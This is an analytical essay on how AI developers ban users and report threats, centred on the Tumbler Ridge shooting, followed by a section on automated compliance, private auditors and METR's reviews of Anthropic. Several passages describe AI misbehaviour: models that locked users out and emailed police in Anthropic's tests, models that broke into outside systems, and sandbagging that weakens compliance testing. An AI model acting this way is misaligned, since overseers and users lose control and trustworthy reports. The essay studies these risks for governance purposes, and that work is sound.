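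At least about 0.37% of bans were wrong, assuming that every overturned ban was a mistake. This estimate uses a method that Meta's employees proposed for content removals. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost accounts by mistake. The true number is probably far lower, since someone who opened a hundred throwaway accounts is unlikely to appeal, but the range of possible values is very wide.

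Anthropic also filed 15,079 reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. The classifier's reports carry more risk of the kind of false accusation that led Google to close the account of Mark, the San Francisco father. The figures do not include users whom Anthropic reported to police over threats of violence.

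Anthropic's published case studies cover few of the accounts it has banned. According to a 2026 summary on goargulaainews.web.app, a news aggregator, Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse over a year and found that 560 had used AI to write malware. Anthropic banned more than a thousand times as many accounts in the second half of 2025 alone.

The general terms of the three companies give a banned user different protections.

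| Company | Advance notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promised only before it deletes an inactive account | Not promised | Through the support team |
| Anthropic | Not required | Not promised | Yes, by asking for a review |
| Google | When reasonably possible | Yes, unless this would, for example, harm an investigation | Yes, but at most two reviews in child-abuse cases |

Google's written terms are the most generous, but Mark received only a list of possible reasons. All three companies decide appeals against their own bans. Europeans have stronger rights where the Digital Services Act applies, but Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of its Claude.ai service.

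### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The dead included five students and an educational assistant from the local secondary school. The attack injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Within two weeks OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

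O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to contact the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the American law firm Edelson, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

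OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, its heaviest sanction, but told nobody outside the company at the time. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, despite having a system to detect banned users who return (CP24, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

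OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may already have adopted them by the day of the shooting. Applying them to accounts it had already banned might have produced a warning in time, but O'Leary did not mention doing so.

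### What Canada asked for

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives (Engadget, *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*), and British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. The inquest will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons and whether public services failed her (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

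The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. The company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Victims and their families have sued the company. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported in September that the province was also suing in California, but The Canadian Press wrote a month later only that the province was pursuing legal options.

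Pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether this meant a new law or the bill already before Parliament (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

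That bill, C-34, dates from June 2026. It would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful answers and direct users in crisis to human help. Each regulated service would have to publish a safety plan describing any procedure it has for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, with data on how often it does so. Penalties would reach 3% of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, and more for criminal offences, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out that companies would not have to report anyone, though the new regulator could issue guidance on when they should.

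British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The province wants clear, enforceable rules on identifying and reporting credible threats. Others think the bill goes too far. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article posted by a Canadian civil-liberties group, predicts that companies will take the disclosure duty as encouragement to pass on private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

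Parliament had enacted none of this by 5 December 2026. The bill was still in committee, where the responsible minister had cited Tumbler Ridge in its defence the week before, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill also leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations, which the law professor Geist criticises in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

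### Where to set the reporting threshold

OpenAI has faced public anger for reporting too much as well as too little. In August 2025, two months after it banned the shooter, it disclosed that human reviewers read the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and may refer an imminent threat to the police. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, described furious reactions from people who had thought their chats were private.

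Both complaints have force, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom will write about violence this year and then commit a serious attack.

| Rule for telling the police | Future attackers reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a target, means and time | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| User shows serious intent, without a plan | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

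The looser rule leads to reports on 40 more attackers and 9,500 more innocent people, or about 240 innocent people for each extra attacker. If a quarter of the 40 extra reports on attackers prevented an attack, the police would look into about 950 people for each attack prevented. That may well be worth it if an officer only talks to them, since an unwelcome visit is a much smaller harm than a death. It looks worse if the police arrive armed, or if people with violent thoughts stop telling anyone about them. Reviewers would also have to read many conversations that they did not report.

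Companies now have a financial reason to choose the looser reporting rule. OpenAI faces lawsuits over a report it did not make, while an innocent user it reports may never learn where the police got their name. The duty to file suspicious activity reports, the closest existing equivalent, created the same imbalance for banks. But a mistaken warning about a shooting brings police to someone's door, whereas a mistaken bank report usually stays in a database.

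The June 2025 decision looks indefensible in hindsight, but a company must apply its rule to every similar account. Outsiders cannot judge the old threshold unless they know how many other people OpenAI banned for violent conversations that month without telling the police. OpenAI could easily have reported 50 people, but reporting 50,000 would have swamped the police. Bill C-34's requirement to publish referrals would help, and it would help more if companies also had to count the violent-content bans they did not refer, and if the police recorded how many referrals proved serious.

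### Identity checks and ownership rules

Developers also exclude customers because of who they are. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban, which Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in those places. A Singapore company would lose access if a Shenzhen firm owned 60% of it. It is less clear whether a 45% stake would have the same effect, because majority ownership is only one example of the control that the rule covers.

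Anthropic's block on sales to Chinese firms was the first such restriction by an American AI company, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups it might affect. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with intelligence agencies. It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using its models to train rival ones, which is a commercial interest as well as a security concern.

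Anthropic's rule works like an export control, but no government ordered it. The US government's rule on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad came more than a year later and lets suppliers apply for a licence. Anthropic announced no equivalent process. A private company can act faster than a government, and Anthropic loses sales because of its rule, but a company that it wrongly classes as Chinese can appeal only to Anthropic.

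In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, citing a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, saying this was the only way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). One of them, Fable 5, returned worldwide on 1 July.

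Cases like this give developers a reason to verify their customers' identities, as some governments want cloud providers to do. OpenAI had already begun in April 2025 to require some organisations to verify a government-issued identity document before using its most advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return. Checks on ordinary ChatGPT users might have exposed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, but they would also attach a legal name to every private conversation and shut out people without an accepted document. It seems more reasonable to require identification for the few capabilities that could do the most damage than for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

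### Should a model report wrongdoing itself?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, software raised the alarm and people decided how to respond. An AI agent with access to email could do both. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests of its Claude Opus 4 model that included invented cases of serious wrongdoing by the user. When testers gave the model control of a computer and told it to take initiative, it often locked users out of their systems or emailed the police and journalists. In one test it emailed American drug regulators about falsified clinical trial data. The tests combined unusual instructions with unusually free access to tools, so they are poor evidence of how often a customer would meet such behaviour.

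Kushal Agrawal and colleagues later tested models from several developers with staged misconduct and found that the models varied widely in how readily they reported it. Models were more likely to report it when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less likely when the task was more complex or they had an obvious alternative. A company that deploys an agent can therefore change how readily the agent reports misconduct with an instruction written for another purpose.

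Developers currently tell their models not to report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once other options have failed. For now it wants Claude to rule this out unless someone has authorised it, because it thinks the model's judgment is not good enough, mistakes would be serious and society has not set up ways to handle such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent document, forbids models to act as self-appointed enforcers of law or morality.

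The best argument against this position is that replacing staff with agents could make fraud easier. Large frauds have usually needed the help of employees, some of whom refuse or talk, and an obedient agent removes that obstacle. An agent also has no job to lose if it reports a fraud. But an agent sees only the files it is given, so it could mistake an accountant investigating forged invoices for the forger. Somebody could also plant false evidence. If agents handled 100 million tasks a day and mistook one in a million for a serious crime, they would make 100 false accusations daily, and it is unclear who would be responsible for them.

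The developers' rule is right for now, mostly because of those errors. An agent can still refuse to continue, explain why, and raise the matter with a person or a reporting channel that its operator has set up. This does not help when the managers who run the channel are the culprits. Legislators could name an outside body to receive agents' reports in such cases, and require a human investigator to check the evidence before anyone acts on it.

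## Governing advanced AI through automated compliance and private auditors, 2023 to 2026

AI developers judge other people's conduct when they ban accounts, but a regulated company must also show that it follows the rules itself. AI can do much of that work, which is called automated compliance, and several plans for governing advanced AI depend on it. The incentives differ from those in private rule enforcement. A bank tends to report too many customers because it loses little by reporting an innocent one, whereas a company has reason to underreport its own failures because reporting them invites a fine or a lawsuit. The main risk is therefore a false finding of compliance, which harms mostly the public.

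### Will compliance become almost free?

*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) argues that AI will soon make the usual objection to new regulation, its cost, out of date. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that compliance staff mostly read rules, summarise documents, assess risks and write reports, which is simpler than much of the legal work that language models already do. Ohm goes through the European Union's AI Act, which critics call cripplingly burdensome, and finds that AI can do at least part of every task it imposes, from technical documentation to staff training.

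Ohm's claim covers only the cost of paperwork and the judgment that goes into it. It excludes, for example, what police would spend to replace their systems if a law banned facial recognition. Ohm also accepts that AI cannot fully automate compliance with a rule that requires people to deal with one another, such as one requiring a board to review a decision.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, agree with Ohm that automation will lower compliance costs, but they expect more of the cost to remain. Some safety tests need human attackers, and guards have to protect data centres in person. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), software could not shorten the wait. They also criticise Ohm for largely ignoring timing, because legislators who know that costs will eventually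 fall still have to decide whether to regulate now, while compliance is expensive.

### A rule that waits for the technology

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose a compromise called an automatability trigger. Congress would pass a rule now that would take effect only once AI could do the compliance work cheaply. This would give supporters of regulation a firm commitment and opponents a limit on the cost.

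Their sample law fines anyone who exports, without permission, a model that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the commerce secretary finds that an automated tool can identify such models. The tool must have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every firm the law covers, and produce a summary that a person can check.

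Much depends on how a rule is drafted. Suppose Congress copies the 1% and $10,000 limits into a law requiring AI developers to report, every quarter, each time one of their models broke into an outside computer system. One developer has a million transcripts (records of what its models did), and a handful show a break-in. A tool to find them costs $4,000 to run, and checking each transcript it flags takes $50 worth of an employee's time.

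| | First tool | Later tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless transcripts flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harmless transcripts to check | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cost of running the tool | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of checking | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Total for each report | $504,000 | $9,000 |

The first tool meets the 1% limit, and its $4,000 price seems to meet the cost limit too. If the secretary counts only that price, the duty takes effect immediately and costs the developer half a million dollars a quarter. If the secretary also counts the cost of checking, the duty does not take effect until the later tool is available. An error rate of 1% may be good enough for judging a few hundred models a year, but it is far too high for finding rare events in a million records. Banks have the same problem when they search for money launderers.

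Suppose the law also requires a board committee to discuss each report, which takes $15,000 of the directors' time. The total cost then stays above the $10,000 trigger however good the AI becomes, so the duty never takes effect. A trigger of this kind should count only the costs that AI can reduce.

The sample law leaves the finding to the commerce secretary's "reasonable discretion". O'Keefe and Frazier concede in a shorter version of their argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, that nothing forces the secretary to make the finding, so an administration that dislikes regulation could put it off for years. Developers could also cause delay, because the firms best able to build the tool are the ones it would bring under the law, and they have little reason to sell it.

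To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of break-ins, a tester needs about 300 known cases, and the tool has to find every one. Real cases are scarce, so the tester would have to invent most of them. The tester would need developers' records to make them realistic, and would therefore depend on the companies the test will affect.

O'Keefe and Frazier say legislators could add provisions to force a decision. The simplest is probably a deadline after which the duty applies unless the secretary has published test results showing that no tool qualifies. If the secretary did nothing, the rule would then take effect instead of being blocked.

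A final date does not help if the danger comes before it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could make regulation too late, but they think an AI too weak to automate compliance will usually be less dangerous. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a partial counterexample. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models got into real outside systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search for such cases, reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from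 January.

Marino and Lane (2026) predicted this kind of failure in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They argue that AI systems change too quickly for human checkers, so software will have to do the checking. But a program can only check the information it receives, and if that is incomplete, it may pass a system that breaks the rules. TD Bank's monitoring failed in the same way on a far larger scale, because it left out most of the bank's transactions.

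Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about coverage, but four known cases are a weak test of accuracy, because a tool that missed one case in five would still find all four 41% of the time.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved compliance tool properly, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. A firm that misled the tool would lose this safe harbour. The safe harbour for banks protects a bank that reports too much, whereas a developer would gain most from an approved tool that found little, so regulators would need to keep testing the tool after approving it.

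### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that private firms check AI developers' compliance under state supervision. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, and that the private standards bodies that fill the gap answer more to industry than to voters. Hadfield was affiliated with the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark with Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that their plan would regulate.

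In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it, and every car company must hire one. The regulator might require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. It can also fine its clients if the government allows. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is supposed to keep quality up. The government checks the results and can suspend a licence. It might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

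Hadfield and Clark warn that a regulator that sells its services to AI companies may help them cheat, and that a government may spend too little on supervision. They cite the credit rating agencies, which the law shielded from liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also say that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI. Frontier AI is close to this situation, because it has only a handful of developers, too few to support many regulators.

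A government can compare regulators by car accident rates because cars crash often, but catastrophes are too rare for this, a problem that their examples avoid. Suppose the clients of a careless regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careful one has a 99.5% chance. The government can hardly tell them apart by results, so it has to judge their methods, which takes the expertise that the scheme assumes it lacks.

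### The White House Accord

The United States has adopted private auditing of AI companies but not licensing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that Congress might later turn the promises into law.

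The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
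| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

Each company will hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the list includes no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The company also chooses its own auditor, as Facebook did under its 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and can presumably replace it.

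Rugaber and colleagues quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wants legal liability and regulation instead. Both criticisms are fair, but a voluntary audit can still be informative if the auditor has enough access and is allowed to publish the findings.

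### What METR could see

METR's reviews are the best available evidence of how such audits might work. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

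On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of how Anthropic's latest risk report assessed misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, so their conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable.

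The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. This finding was useful because readers of the public report could not have discovered it.

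Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Readers can therefore put some trust in this review, but they would not have seen one that Anthropic had vetoed.

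METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. In a companion assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, though outsiders cannot check it.

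Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

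METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against the first charge, but the last charge is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the regulator that supervised TD Bank was able to stop its American retail banks from growing.

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. A company may legitimately stop staff from passing trade secrets to anyone, including an auditor, so employees who are unsure what they can share may prefer to say nothing. A written agreement between the company and the auditor on what staff may disclose would help, but a law would be better because the company could not rewrite it.

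### When the state acts directly

Unlike METR, the Commerce Department can restrict who uses an AI model. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the department used export controls to impose the ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

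No private auditor could have taken the models off the market against Anthropic's wishes. But the department used a tool designed for exports, so American customers lost a product that the order did not forbid them to use. The government has explained little since then, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the review framework. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has to guess what the government will accept is in a similar position to a bank customer who is given no reasons.

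The June order showed that the government could remove a model within days. Three months later, six companies signed the Accord, which the government called voluntary. They may have signed partly to avoid something worse, though they were already taking several of the steps in it.

### Can AI be trusted with the work?

Automated compliance assumes that the AI will try to do the job properly. The threats that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses include "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does worse than it could across many pieces of work. Anthropic thinks its precautions would probably limit any catastrophic harm from this, but notes as a limitation of the assessment that its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

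Sandbagging would be hard to notice in compliance work. Suppose a law requires developers to look for flaws in a model before release, and an AI tester that could find 16 flaws deliberately finds only 10. The regulator receives an honest-looking report that makes the model seem safer than it is. A poor test of an unsafe model can produce the same report as a good test of a safe one, whereas a poor attempt to improve a model usually results in a worse product.

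A regulator that wanted to rely on an AI tester would therefore have to test it, approve a particular model, and repeat the test after each update, since a new version may behave differently. Even a good result might not carry over to real compliance work, because a model may behave better if it recognises the test.

Anthropic's report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. This does no harm as one opinion among several, and it may catch errors, but it is poor evidence of safety because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve the assessment. A compliance tool should at least come from a different developer than the model it checks. Testers should also plant known flaws without telling the tool and count how many it reports. This would expose a tool that doesn't search thoroughly or withholds what it finds, as well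 as one that can't find the flaws.

### What banks and platforms suggest

Banks learned to protect themselves with paperwork, and firms now send the government 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year. If AI makes documents nearly free to produce, AI developers could protect themselves the same way. Anthropic's August report already spends more than 65 pages on misalignment alone. The risk of excessive paperwork is smaller than in banking because a regulator can read six companies' reports, but it would grow if the law covered thousands of firms. Ohm also warns that cheap compliance could encourage laws too complex for people to understand.

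Regulators also tend to measure what is easy to count. Companies that sell AI agents to banks advertise the hours they save, and the European Union can count the decisions that platforms reverse after complaints but not the decisions that were wrong. The Accord's first deadlines are for forming a team, hiring an auditor or holding a meeting, which are also easy to count. A company could meet all these deadlines without making any model safer. It would be more informative to publish how many planted flaws each company's tests found, and how many its auditor found afterwards.

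A government that relies on private auditors may also lose the ability to judge them. FinCEN receives the banks' reports but does not track what agencies do with them, so it cannot tell banks which suspicions were right. In AI the loss could be worse, because the methods are new and a few companies and evaluators employ most of the people who understand them. An agency that has never tested a frontier model itself will struggle to recognise a bad audit.

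Supporters of private auditors reply that government agencies could not do the work. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to hire top engineers, and that public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new testing technology. Agencies also have limited access to AI companies, while METR has already worked inside several. Waiting for a well-staffed public regulator could mean several years without outside review.

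The government's lack of access and staff is a good reason to use private auditors now, but it does not justify letting companies choose them. Congress could solve the access problem by giving approved auditors a legal right of entry. The staff shortage is harder to fix, though an agency needs far fewer engineers to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests than to run all of them. The agency could assign an auditor to each company, bill the company and receive the findings without redactions. Anthropic could then keep its trade secrets from competitors while the government still received any unwelcome findings.
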